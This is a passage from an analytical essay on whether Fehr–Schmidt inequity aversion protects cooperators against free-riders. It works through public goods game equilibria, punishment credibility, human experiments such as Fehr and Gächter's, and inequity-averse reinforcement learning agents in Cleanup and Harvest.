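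If m stays the same, one free-rider is less likely to make an inequity-averse agent stop contributing in a larger group. With ten players and m = 0.4, one free-rider is a ninth of each contributor's partners, and an agent with α = 1 and β = 0.8 is just willing to keep contributing. But if the group multiplies contributions by 1.6 whatever its size and divides the result, m falls to 0.16 with ten players, and the agent needs β of at least 0.84 to contribute at all. With m fixed, the threshold for β does not fall as the group grows, unlike the altruist's threshold, because the inequity-averse agent responds to the average gap rather than the total benefit.

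Four agents may fail to cooperate even if they all have suitable preferences. In the last row of the table, an agent that contributes alone gets −12 instead of 20, so everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, much as foraging separately is in a stag hunt.

The prospect of withdrawal can deter a free-rider that has to move first. Fehr and Schmidt argue that in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player has a reason to cooperate if an inequity-averse partner will see its move before responding. They cite two experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who moved simultaneously. In the four-player game, a selfish first mover would earn 32 by contributing if the other three then coordinated on contributing, and 20 by free-riding if they coordinated on withdrawing. When everyone moves at once, the free-rider's choice cannot influence the others, so the prospect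 of withdrawal gives it no reason to contribute.

### Why an aversion to being behind does not produce contributions

An agent with α but no β fails the condition m + β ≥ 1 at any m below 1. In the all-or-nothing game, it earns 44 by free-riding on three contributors and 32 by joining them. It doesn't mind being ahead, so it free-rides, as a selfish player would. If others free-ride, contributing would cost it money and put it behind them. Raising α never changes this. In a group of such agents, everyone earns 20, and nobody is behind or has a reason to change.

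This kind of agent never cooperates, so it never earns less than a free-rider. An agent contributes in this game only if β is high enough, and α then affects how many free-riders it will tolerate. At β = 0.8, the share of free-riders it tolerates falls from 0.125 at α = 0.8 to 0.11 at α = 1 and 0.03 at α = 5. A designer who raises α to protect a cooperative agent therefore also makes it quicker to stop cooperating with the other contributors.

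### When a threat to punish is credible

α becomes useful when players can punish each other. Suppose a second stage lets each player pay c, with c below 1, to remove 1 unit from another player. Punishing a free-rider then reduces the payoff gap, because the free-rider loses more than the punisher pays. Molenmaker and colleagues used a 1-to-3 ratio in their experiment, which makes c equal to 1/3.

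Fehr and Schmidt describe an equilibrium with n′ "conditionally cooperative enforcers", players who satisfy m + β ≥ 1 and are willing to punish. Everyone else is selfish. All players contribute the same amount g. If a selfish player contributes less, each enforcer removes

(shortfall in contribution) / (n′ − c)

from that player, which leaves the free-rider with exactly the same reward as the enforcers. Punishment thus grows in proportion to the shortfall. This fits the observation of Fehr and Gächter that people punish free-riders more heavily the further they fall below the group's standard.

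With three enforcers, one free-rider and c = 1/3, the shortfall is 20, so each enforcer removes 20/(3 − 1/3) = 7.5 units and pays 2.5. The free-rider's payoff drops from 44 to 44 − 22.5 = 21.5, and each enforcer's drops from 24 to 21.5. The collective return falls by 30, from 116 to 86, because the free-rider loses 22.5 and the enforcers spend 7.5 in total.

The threat to punish is credible only if no enforcer would rather leave the punishing to the others. Suppose an enforcer with α = 1 and β = 0.8 takes one unit less from the free-rider than its share. It saves 1/3, but the free-rider keeps 1 more unit, so the enforcer ends up 2/3 behind the free-rider, at a penalty of 1 × (2/3)/3 = 0.22. It also ends up 1/3 ahead of each of the two other enforcers, at a penalty of 0.8 × (2/3)/3 = 0.18. The total penalty of 0.40 exceeds the saving of 0.33, so the enforcer does its share. If it didn't punish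 at all, its utility would be 21.0 instead of 21.5.

With fewer enforcers, some players contribute but don't punish. Each enforcer falls behind these players by what it spends, which is a further reason to spend less. Including this effect, an enforcer carries out the punishment if

c < α / [(n − 1)(1 + α) − (n′ − 1)(α + β)].

The table applies this condition to the four-player game.

| Enforcers (n′) | Highest c at α = 1, β = 0.8 | α needed at c = 1/3, β = 0.8 |
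|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | no α is high enough |
| 2 | 0.24 | above 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.42 | above 0.7 |

A single enforcer is not enough at c = 1/3. Removing one unit from the free-rider narrows the enforcer's gap with the free-rider by 2/3 of a unit, but opens a gap of 1/3 with each of the two contributors who don't punish. The enforcer has spent money and its total disadvantage is unchanged. A higher α doesn't help, because it gives both changes equal weight. If punishment is cheaper, one strongly averse player can be enough. At c = 0.2, roughly the price Fehr and Schmidt attribute to most of the punishment in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, a lone enforcer needs an α of at least 1.5.

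An inequity-averse agent also gives up on punishment in some other settings where it cannot change the outcome alone. Fehr and Charness describe an ultimatum game with two competing responders and an offer of 3% of the money. If either responder accepts, the proposer keeps 97%. A responder who would reject this offer in the two-player game will accept it if they expect their rival to accept, because rejecting it would not prevent the unequal split.

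For the same reason, each of the three enforcers in the example prefers to punish if it expects both of the others to, and otherwise prefers not to. The punishment stage therefore has one equilibrium in which all three punish and another in which none does, even though every enforcer has higher utility in the first.

The possible outcomes with three inequity-averse agents (α = 1, β = 0.8) and one selfish player are as follows.

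| Outcome | Each of the three earns | Selfish player earns | Collective return | Utility of each of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three subsidize | 24 | 44 | 116 | 17.3 |
| The three withdraw | 20 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| The three contribute and punish | 21.5 | 21.5 | 86 | 21.5 |
| The threat works and everyone contributes | 32 | 32 | 128 | 32 |

Punishing leaves everyone, including the free-rider, slightly better off than withdrawing does, but it wastes much of what the contributions produced. The main benefit comes from the threat, because a selfish player that expects punishment will contribute and get 32 rather than free-ride and get 21.5. Nobody then has to punish, and the group loses nothing. If the free-rider doesn't understand the threat or can't respond to it, the enforcers have to punish repeatedly. Each time, this lowers their own payoffs and leaves the group with 86 instead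 of the 116 it would have if they tolerated the free-rider.

α thus has opposite effects in the two versions of the game. Without punishment, a stronger aversion to being behind makes contributors more likely to withdraw. With punishment, it makes their threat more credible. Fehr and Charness draw the same distinction in their review.

When the conditions hold, any common contribution from 0 (nobody contributes) to 20 (full cooperation) can be an equilibrium in the game with punishment. Fehr and Schmidt argue that players would coordinate on full contribution because it is the only outcome that is both efficient and equal for everyone. This is plausible for people who can reason through the game before they play. It is less convincing for agents that learn by trial and error, because they may settle into universal defection before they discover that punishment can deter free-riding.

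### How well the conditions fit people

Designers can give an artificial agent any α and β, but whether people's preferences meet these conditions is an empirical question. Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of α and β that roughly matched behavior in ultimatum games. They assumed that α is 0 for 30% of people, 0.5 for 30%, 1 for 30% and 4 for 10%, and that β is 0 for 30%, 0.25 for 30% and 0.6 for 40%.

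In a public goods game with four players and m = 0.4 or 0.5, all four would need β = 0.6 for anyone to contribute, and the chance of drawing such a group is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. This prediction is somewhat too pessimistic but close to the results of experiments without punishment. Across the studies that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73% of the 1,042 subjects contributed nothing in the final round. The share was 83% in one set of experiments with m = 0.3 and 57% in a matching set with m = 0.75. The inequity-aversion model predicts a difference in this direction, whereas a model with only selfish players predicts 100% in both sets.

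With punishment at c = 0.2, the same distribution gives a 61% chance that a group of four contains enough enforcers to sustain full cooperation. In the final round of Fehr and Gächter's experiment with punishment, about 80% of subjects contributed everything.

The 61% figure depends on the convenient assumption that everyone with α of 1 or more also has β = 0.6, which Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge is not fully realistic. The choice of 0.6 is also convenient, because it is exactly the minimum required when m = 0.4. If those 40% of people had β = 0.55, there would be no enforcers under the stated conditions.

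Later estimates are less favorable. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found an average α of 0.47 and β of 0.33. With m = 0.4, m + β is 0.73, which is below the threshold for contributing, so a person with average preferences would free-ride in the four-player game even if everyone else contributed. People differ widely, so some may well be above the threshold. Contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption, α was larger than β in only about 40% of the studies' paired estimates, and the two parameters showed no clear correlation.

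The estimates also depend on the setting. Fehr and Charness report results from a version of the same meta-analysis in which α averages 0.27 when one person alone decides how to divide money and 0.73 in strategic games, where players may see each other as opponents. β falls from 0.39 to 0.21. Both changes make people less willing to contribute alongside a free-rider, and the higher α also makes them more willing to punish.

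Charness and Rabin question whether people punish because they dislike inequality. In ultimatum games, only players who have just received an unfair offer can reduce inequality by destroying money, so retaliation would look the same as inequity aversion. The same ambiguity arises in the public goods game, where a free-rider is ahead because it held back. Charness and Rabin therefore ran 29 simpler games with 467 participants. Few participants paid to lower the reward of someone who was ahead, and only a minority lowered it even when doing so was free. They were more willing to do so after the other player had acted selfishly. Charness and Rabin do not claim to have disproved the model, and note that some people may be inequity-averse in some circumstances. If most human punishment is retaliation, however, an artificial agent with a high α would punish in situations where most people would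 not, such as when another agent is ahead through luck.

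## Whether disliking unequal payoffs protects against free-riders

An inequity-averse agent has a motive to respond to a free-rider, but it takes more than a motive to protect anyone. The argument that this preference protects cooperators has five premises:

1. The free-rider ends up with a higher payoff than the agent.
2. The agent can tell that it is behind.
3. The agent has an affordable way to close the gap.
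4. The response hits the free-rider and spares other cooperators.
5. The free-rider then cooperates or leaves.

If a designer only wants the agent not to earn less than a free-rider, inequity aversion is enough as long as the agent can see the payoff gap and close it. In the four-player game, withdrawing contributions closes the gap. But when the three contributors withdraw together, their own payoffs drop from 24 to 20. A designer who cares how much the agent earns therefore also needs the agent's response to target the free-rider and change the free-rider's behavior.

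### When the free-rider is not ahead

In the usual public goods game, every player starts with 20 units, so a free-rider always earns 20 more than a contributor. If players start with different amounts, they can no longer tell from the gap who is free-riding. In the table, an agent with α = 1 and β = 0.8 decides whether to contribute 20. Two of the other players contribute 20 each, and the fourth player varies.

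| Fourth player | Fourth player earns | Agent earns | Utility if the agent contributes | Utility if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-rider, all start with 20 | 44 | 24 | 17.3 | 25.3 |
| Free-rider who starts with 20 while the others start with 50 | 44 | 54 | 51.3 | 47.3 |
| Contributor who starts with 40 while the others start with 20 | 52 | 32 | 25.3 | 33.3 |
| Player who starts with nothing while the others start with 20 | 24 | 24 | 24.0 | 20.0 |

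(The earnings are those that result if the agent contributes.)

The agent keeps contributing when it is grouped with the poor free-rider, because it is already 10 units ahead of the free-rider and withdrawing would put it further ahead of everyone. When it is grouped with the lucky contributor, it withdraws even though everyone in the group has cooperated. Stopping raises its utility by 8, the same gain as with the free-rider in the first row.

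The last row favors inequity aversion. A player with nothing to give contributes zero, as a free-rider does, but doesn't end up with more than the contributors. An agent that compares payoffs leaves this player alone, while one that looks only at contributions might not.

Cooperators who do different jobs can also earn different amounts, so the agent may react to a pay gap even when nobody is free-riding.

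### Seeing what others earn

The agent in the table knows what everyone earns. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, subjects could work this out before they punished, because everyone started with 20 units. In the version without punishment, they learned only the group's total, which is enough to decide whether to withdraw but not whom to blame. When starting amounts are private, as in the experiment by Molenmaker and colleagues, even individual contributions can mislead. A contributor who assumes that everyone started with 20 units would think the player in the last row, who started with nothing, earned 44 units instead of 24.

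Experiments with inequity-averse learning agents usually let each agent see the others' rewards. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) object that agents rarely have this information outside a simulation. Car manufacturers, for example, have no reason to share their self-driving cars' objectives with one another.

In their own experiments, published in October 2026, an agent sees what the others observe and do during training, but not their rewards. It learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, then applies the same prediction to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in that agent's place. These estimates replace the true rewards in the inequity-aversion formula.

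Rewards can be misleading about who is ahead even when they are accurate. In Cleanup, an agent that has just eaten an apple seems to be doing much better than one that is cleaning the river, although the cleaning will soon make apples grow for both. Mohamed and colleagues therefore add a "look-ahead", the agent's estimate of the future rewards available from the other's position. These are the averages over eight training runs with five agents who could all see the whole map:

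| Agents in Cleanup | Collective return | Return of the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish learners | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

This comparison does not establish that estimates work better than true rewards, because only the agents with estimates had the look-ahead, and the researchers tuned the strength of the preference separately for each design. With true rewards, a strong penalty for being ahead made agents stop eating altogether, so the tuned penalty was weak. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that misjudging the cleaners caused this, but they did not test the explanation directly.

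The look-ahead also failed when each agent could see only a 15 × 15 window around itself. Agents without memory that used estimated rewards collected no apples with the look-ahead and 111 without it, even though the estimates were still almost perfectly correlated with the true rewards (0.98 to 0.99). Agents with true rewards collected none with it and 573 without it. The agents could tell what another agent had just earned but not how good its position was, so they reacted to gaps that did not exist.

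In another test, two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, which the others could not see. Those two got about twice the return of the rest. The same happened when agents knew the true rewards, so the missing information made little difference in this case.

These results show that inequity-averse agents can cooperate without access to one another's rewards. They provide less evidence about whether inequity aversion protects against free-riders, because all agents in a group had the same preference and none was a committed free-rider. The method also requires agents to see one another's observations during training, and the developer of a free-riding agent may not want to share that agent's observations.

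### The price of closing the gap

Punishment, unlike withdrawal, costs the agent money. Whether an inequity-averse agent will pay depends on the price and on how many others also punish.

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, punishment points became more expensive as a player bought more of them. Each point takes 4.4 units from a free-rider who has earned 44. A player's first two points cost 1 unit each, but the ninth and tenth cost 5 each, so buying them would widen the gap between the player's earnings and the free-rider's. Five points in total are about enough to close the gap. If two contributors buy two points each and the third buys one, the free-rider is left with 22 and the contributors with 22, 22 and 23.

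People punished more than that. In groups that stayed together, members who contributed 14 to 20 units less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. That many points would leave the free-rider in the example with 14 units, well behind the players who punished it. A group that only wanted to close the gap would have punished less. However, subjects chose their points at the same time, so some of the excess may reflect poor coordination rather than a wish to push the free-rider below everyone else.

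A cleaner test sets the price of punishment so that it cannot reduce the gap between the punisher and the free-rider. If removing 1 unit costs 1 unit, the punisher stays just as far behind the free-rider and becomes worse off relative to everyone else, so an agent with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences has no reason to punish. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) ran this test in a three-player cooperation game, and many cooperators still punished defectors. Some defectors had punished cooperators when punishment was cheaper, but they stopped when it could no longer improve their relative position. The researchers concluded that cooperators punish mainly to retaliate, not to reduce inequality.

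By contrast, *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2013) attributes punishment in public goods experiments to an aversion to earning less than others. But free-riders in the standard experiment also earn more than contributors, so a model based on either this aversion or a dislike of free-riding can fit the data.

Keeping the punishment secret doesn't separate the two motives either. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) measured how much people would pay to punish someone who would never find out about it. This rules out deterrence as a motive, but secret punishment still lowers the target's payoff, so it would satisfy someone who dislikes having less than others. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, which uses a set of economic games to tell motives apart,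 describes the question as "still hotly contested".

This makes experiments on human punishment weaker evidence for inequity aversion than they first appear. They show that many people will pay to punish free-riders, but an artificial agent designed only to reduce payoff gaps will stop punishing them once punishment no longer narrows those gaps, even where people would continue.

In a 2012 review, Guala argued that people rarely punish others at a personal loss outside the laboratory. In small societies without courts or police, people mostly gossip about offenders, ridicule them or avoid them, which requires little sacrifice. When they do use harsher sanctions, they tend to agree on them first, so that no one has to make the sacrifice or risk revenge alone. According to Guala, the experiments show that people are capable of punishing at a personal loss, but not that such punishment sustains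 cooperation elsewhere.

Punishment can be important even if it is rare, because people seldom have to carry out a threat that works, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model. But this argument does not show that the threat exists, since a group in which nobody would ever punish also has no punishment to observe. To distinguish these cases, we have to look at what people do after someone breaks a rule.

Another reply is that ridicule and exclusion are forms of punishment too, and that coordination keeps the burden on each punisher bearable. Fehr and Gächter give one example in which individuals punished at great risk to themselves. During the American fuel shortage of 1979, drivers got into fistfights with people who pushed into the line at gas stations, and one person was shot for pushing in. Their other example is the kind of sanction that Guala considers typical. During the British miners' strike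 of 1984, communities excluded strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs.

I lean toward drawing only limited conclusions about artificial agents from this debate. The rules of a laboratory game let players fine free-riders cheaply, but an agent with the same dislike of unequal payoffs may have no comparable penalty to use elsewhere.

### Who the response hits

Withdrawal harms the other contributors as well as the free-rider. When one of the three contributors stops, each of the other players loses 8, so the free-rider bears a third of the total loss and the two remaining contributors bear the rest. In a group of ten with one free-rider, the remaining contributors would bear eight-ninths of it.

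In an experiment that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr published in 2001, 44 students stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by their three partners. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when their partners gave more. Just under a third gave nothing regardless of what their partners gave. The conditional cooperators resemble inequity-averse players in the four-player game, but many gave somewhat less than their partners did. A player with β above 0.6 would match an equal contribution by all three. A dislike of being exploited could produce the same pattern without any concern for payoff gaps.

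Cooperation tends to break down in a group that mixes these types. Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play ten periods with punishment and ten without. In the final period without punishment, 75% contributed nothing when groups changed every period, as did 53% when groups stayed the same. Cooperators had no way to single out free-riders, so they could respond only by no longer contributing themselves.

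People can aim punishment at one person, but they don't always aim it at free-riders. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten periods with punishment and ten without, and each unit a player spent on punishment took three units from the target. They call punishment "antisocial" if the target contributed at least as much as the punisher.

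Antisocial punishment was uncommon in places such as Boston and Melbourne, but in Muscat and Athens some people punished high contributors about as heavily as low ones. The table gives the average contribution, out of 20, in seven of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
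| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, the option to punish made no statistically significant difference to contributions. Earlier experiments of this kind in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

Revenge is a likely reason for antisocial punishment. Players did not learn who had punished them, but they had obvious grounds to suspect high contributors, and across all cities they punished contributors more after being punished. Antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, though these are only correlations between countries. Herrmann and colleagues mention several other possible motives, including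 a taste for dominance and resentment of people whose generosity makes others look bad.

An inequity-averse agent would avoid much of this. If everyone starts with the same amount, a player who contributed at least as much as the agent is not ahead of it, so there is no gap to close. But fines can create a gap. Suppose two agents in Harvest have equal rewards and one fires its fining beam at the other by mistake. The shooter loses 1 and the target loses 50, so the target is 49 behind. If the target fires back, both have lost 51, which closes the gap but leaves the collective return 102 lower than before the first shot.

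Something like this may have happened in Mohamed and colleagues' version of Harvest, where seven inequity-averse agents with access to true rewards averaged a collective return of −1,935, compared with 211 for selfish learners. Only fines could have pushed the return so far below zero, and there were no selfish agents to provoke fines. The −1,935 average is very uncertain (95% interval about ±4,600), so a few disastrous runs probably account for most of the loss. With estimated rewards and the look-ahead, inequity-averse agents averaged 271, but the tuning had also given them a weaker aversion to being behind.

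### Whether the free-rider changes course or leaves

Human free-riders often do change course when others can punish them. These are the average contributions, out of 20, in Fehr and Gächter's experiment.

| Groups | Without punishment: all periods | Without punishment: final period | With punishment: all periods | With punishment: final period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups every period | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
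| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

When the researchers introduced punishment halfway through a session, contributions jumped in the very next period, before anyone had received a punishment point, so the threat was enough to make many subjects contribute more. It worked best in stable groups. In five of the ten stable groups, all four members contributed everything in the final period. No common standard emerged in the changing groups, where the most frequent contribution in the final period was 15 units, chosen by only 14% of subjects.

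In stable groups, punishing may also benefit the punisher. Roberts (2013) argues in *When Punishment Pays* that much of the experimental evidence comes from repeated games, in which a punisher can expect to gain from the cooperation that follows. A selfish player with enough foresight might then punish too, and inequity aversion would add little. Such gains can't explain the results in Fehr and Gächter's changing groups, where a punisher had almost no chance of meeting the same people again and contributions still tripled.

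People respond less reliably to punishment elsewhere. Herrmann and colleagues found that below-average contributors gave more after being punished in 15 of the 16 cities, but the increase was statistically significant in only 11. The increase was smallest where contributors also risked punishment, which makes sense because free-riders there had less reason to start contributing. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* notes that even when cooperation increases, the losses from punishment sometimes exceed the gains from cooperation, although longer interactions and coordinated punishment make a net benefit more likely.

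*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) studied groups of five selfish agents that learned by trial and error while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round, an agent could punish its partner, which reduced its own payoff by 10 and the partner's by 3, but an agent that punished a defector received a bonus. In one version the bonus was 7, so punishing a defector left the punisher 3 worse off overall. In the other it was 12, which left the punisher 2 better off.

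When punishing a defector reduced the punisher's own payoff by a net 3, the agents learned neither to punish nor to cooperate. Punishing defectors improved an agent's public reputation, and in some groups agents chose their partners by reputation, but this was not enough to make punishment worthwhile. Inequity aversion would not have helped, because punisher and target both lost 3 and the gap between them stayed the same. When punishing a defector increased the punisher's payoff, every type of group learned to cooperate.

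For roughly the first 140 episodes, agents often punished cooperators, so they had little reason to cooperate. They then learned to punish only defectors, and cooperation rose sharply around episode 350. As defectors became rarer, agents had fewer opportunities to profit from punishing them, and some defection persisted.

Dasgupta and Musolesi also let uninvolved agents punish, either instead of the partner or as well as the partner. Groups with both kinds of punishment cooperated most but had the lowest collective return, because agents kept punishing cooperators and had twice as many chances to do so. When only partners could punish, groups cooperated somewhat less but earned more.

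The study supports the claim that punishment can change the behavior of free-riders that learn. It doesn't show that inequity aversion would lead agents to punish, because the punishment was motivated by a bonus that depended on the target's actions, not its earnings. The result also wouldn't carry over to a free-rider whose policy is fixed.

The remaining possibility is that the free-rider leaves. Partner selection in Dasgupta and Musolesi's study comes close to this, since agents learned to choose cooperators almost every time. Partner selection slightly raised cooperation and evened out the cycles of defection and punishment. But an agent could not refuse a partner who had chosen it, so a defector could still choose cooperators and exploit them.

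Real exclusion would suit an inequity-averse agent well. Suppose the three contributors in the four-player game can expel the free-rider at no cost. If the marginal return stays at 0.4, they still earn 24 each, because the free-rider contributed nothing. Nobody in the group now earns more than anyone else, so they have no reason to withdraw. The expelled player keeps its 20, which brings the collective return to 92. It would be 116 if the contributors tolerated the free-rider, 89 if they closed the gap at Fehr and Gächter's prices, and 80 if they withdrew.

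If the project instead pays out 1.6 times the contributions and divides the money among the members, expulsion raises each contributor's payoff to 32 and the collective return stays at 116. In both cases, a selfish player who expects to be expelled for free-riding would do better to contribute and earn 32. Expulsion requires a good that the group can stop someone from using. The contributors to a clean river in Cleanup cannot do this unless the rules let them remove another agent from the game.

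## Inequity-averse learning agents in Cleanup and Harvest

Agents in Cleanup and Harvest cannot expel anyone. An agent that falls behind a free-rider can change how much it cleans or eats, or it can fire the fining beam. Earlier researchers had given learning agents Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion only in games without a changing state, such as the public goods game. Hughes and colleagues extended it to multi-step games and tested it in these two. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), but the published title uses "improves cooperation" instead of "resolves". The weaker wording fits the results better, because each half of the preference worked well in one game and did little in the other.

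### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

In the public goods game, all players receive their payoffs at the same moment, so the gap between two players is a simple subtraction. In Cleanup, one agent may eat an apple at step 10 and another at step 20. If agents compared rewards step by step, the first would be ahead at step 10 and the second at step 20, although each has eaten one apple. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave every agent a trace, a running total of its rewards that fades over time:

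eⱼ now = γλ × eⱼ one step earlier + rⱼ now

Here γ is the discount factor that agents apply to future rewards, and λ also controls how quickly the trace fades. The training reward follows the Fehr–Schmidt formula, except that the two penalties depend on gaps between agents' traces instead of their rewards. Every agent can see everyone's trace at each step. If traces fade by 3% per step, the first agent's apple still counts for 0.74 when the second agent eats its apple at step 20, so the gap is only 0.26.

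Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. These values are not comparable with the α = 1 and β = 0.8 of the four-player game, because here an agent is penalized at every step while the gap lasts. Suppose an agent that is level with the others eats one apple, and nobody eats anything afterward. With traces that fade by 3% per step, its lead starts at 1 and adds up to about 33 over time. At β = 0.05, the penalties total 1.7, which is more than the apple's reward of 1.

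In general, an agent that is ahead of everyone and stays ahead does better to leave an apple uneaten if β is above 1 − γλ (the threshold is slightly higher if the agent discounts later penalties). A very small β can therefore mean a strong aversion. This may partly explain why agents in Mohamed and colleagues' experiments stopped eating when the penalty for being ahead was strong. Mohamed and colleagues settled on a β of 0.03 for groups of three and seven.

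The same accumulation makes α = 5 a very strong aversion. In a group of five, an agent whose trace is 10 below one other agent's loses 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 points at every step, while it would lose only 1 point by firing a fine.

### Which aversion worked in which game

The five agents in each group learned independently. Hughes and colleagues trained them with A3C, a standard algorithm in which 24 copies of each agent play at the same time in separate copies of the game. They compared groups of agents penalized for being ahead, and groups penalized for being behind, with selfish agents trained with the same algorithm.

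| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion to being ahead (β) | Large improvement, but most of the group must have it | Small improvement, with all five agents averse |
| Aversion to being behind (α) | No improvement | Large improvement, even with one averse agent in five |

In Cleanup, an agent penalized for having eaten more than the others can reduce the penalty by eating less or by cleaning the river, which makes apples grow for everyone. Hughes and colleagues argue that agents soon learn to clean through trial and error, because cleaning reduces the penalty fastest. In groups where all five agents had this penalty, two came to clean large amounts of waste consistently, and the collective return was high.

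Many such agents are needed because the penalty acts only on agents that have it. It applies when such an agent is eating well while others are not, and it turns that agent from a free-rider into a contributor. It puts no pressure on a selfish agent that stays in the apple field. An agent that cleans while others eat falls behind them, and β then has no effect on it.

In Cleanup, an agent averse to being behind has a reason to fine those who are eating. A fined agent learns that its current behavior lowers its reward, but it still has to discover that it should walk to the river and clean. Hughes and colleagues suggest that fines may push agents to try new behavior without making cleaning more attractive. An agent averse to being behind also finds cleaning less attractive, since it earns nothing while it cleans and falls further behind. This matches the public goods game, where an agent averse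 only to being behind (α but no β) never contributes.

Cooperating in Harvest means leaving apples on the trees, and fines are well suited to teaching this. When an agent overharvests, it gets ahead, another agent soon fines it, and it learns to avoid overharvesting. One agent with α was enough to make the harvest sustainable in a group with four selfish learners.

Aversion to being ahead doesn't reliably discourage harmful picking in Harvest, because whether an agent is ahead depends on which apples are near it, and this changes quickly. The penalty for being ahead can discourage an agent from picking in a dense patch, which does little harm, but it doesn't discourage an agent that is behind from taking the last apple in a patch, which does permanent harm.

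### What happened when the penalties came late

Selfish learners have trouble in both games partly because free-riding does its damage long after the act. Inequity aversion could help by making free-riding less rewarding overall or by penalizing it sooner. Hughes and colleagues tested whether the timing mattered by delivering the same penalties after a delay.

In Cleanup, the delay removed the benefit of aversion to being ahead. In Harvest, agents averse to being behind no longer policed effectively, and the researchers concluded that the penalty has to coincide with the overconsumption. Apart from some extra discounting, a delay barely changes the sum of the penalties. An agent that could work out all the consequences of its actions would therefore have behaved nearly the same with or without the delay, but these learners did not.

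The preference thus worked partly by helping agents learn, because it attached an immediate penalty to an act. This makes the experiments weak evidence about whether cooperation between inequity-averse agents is stable. A different penalty might have worked as well if it were just as prompt, and agents that can already foresee the distant effects of overharvesting would have less need for such a penalty. A prompt penalty still helps only if it discourages harmful behavior. In Cleanup, the penalty for being behind was also prompt, but it had no benefit.

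### Why an aversion to being ahead is easy to exploit

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that agents averse to being ahead are quite exploitable. These agents have no aversion to being behind, so they have no reason to fine a free-rider.

In one of the researchers' simpler tests, two agents are in separate rooms, and all the apples are in one of them. The agent with the apples can press a button that sends every apple it has not yet eaten to the other room. Selfish learners did not press it. Agents averse to being ahead pressed it significantly more often, even though pressing it could only reduce their own reward and the recipient had done nothing to earn the apples.

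A second test shows the corresponding weakness of an aversion to being behind. One agent starts with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent can press a button that destroys whatever the richer one has not yet eaten. Agents averse to being behind pressed it even though doing so gained them no apples. The richer agent had not free-ridden on anyone, since its lead came entirely from the starting allocation.

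In the four-player public goods game, an agent with β = 0.8 and no α stops contributing when grouped with a free-rider. Withdrawing is harder in Cleanup, where nobody earns anything if everyone stops cleaning. An agent may therefore keep cleaning alongside a free-rider to get at least a few apples.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) found that this happened even with selfish learners. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, they trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. In all ten runs with selfish learners, one agent cleaned and the other ate almost all the apples.

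With inequity-averse pairs, one agent still did the cleaning in seven of the ten runs, both cleaned in two, and neither cleaned in one. The amount of cleaning was about the same as with selfish learners, but rewards were more equal. On an index where 1 means equal rewards, the average rose from 0.34 to 0.60. Wei and colleagues attribute this mainly to free-riders leaving some apples for the cleaner. The cleaner was therefore better protected because its partner was inequity-averse, since a selfish partner would have had no reason to leave it any apples.

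### What the fines in Harvest cost

Aversion to being behind defends against free-riders in Harvest because it changes how selfish agents behave. But each fine lowers the collective return by 51, and Hughes and colleagues call this way of achieving cooperation grossly inefficient because fines used up huge amounts of reward. Even so, groups with agents averse to being behind had a higher collective return than selfish groups and ate more apples.

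*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) reports a collective return in Harvest of 750 for Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents, compared with 485 for its own selfish learners. Roughly five successful fines would cancel that gain of 265, so a group that landed one more fine every 200 steps would lose almost all of it over a 1,000-step episode.

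Unlike the players in Fehr and Schmidt's model, who foresee punishment, agents that learn by trial and error discover fines by receiving them, so the group has to lose reward on at least some fines.

The defense also depends on how little an agent loses by fining another. Suppose an agent averse to being behind is level with three others, while the fourth is ahead. A hit wipes out the fourth agent's lead, but the agent that fires loses 1 and so falls 1 behind each of the other three. Firing is therefore worthwhile once the fourth agent's trace is slightly more than 3 ahead.

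In this group of five, a lone punisher reduces its total disadvantage only if each point it spends removes more than 4 from the target. The beam removes 50. If it removed only 3, the punisher would have no reason to fire, however large its α, as in the four-player game. The success of one policing agent in five may therefore not carry over to settings where each point spent on punishment removes less.

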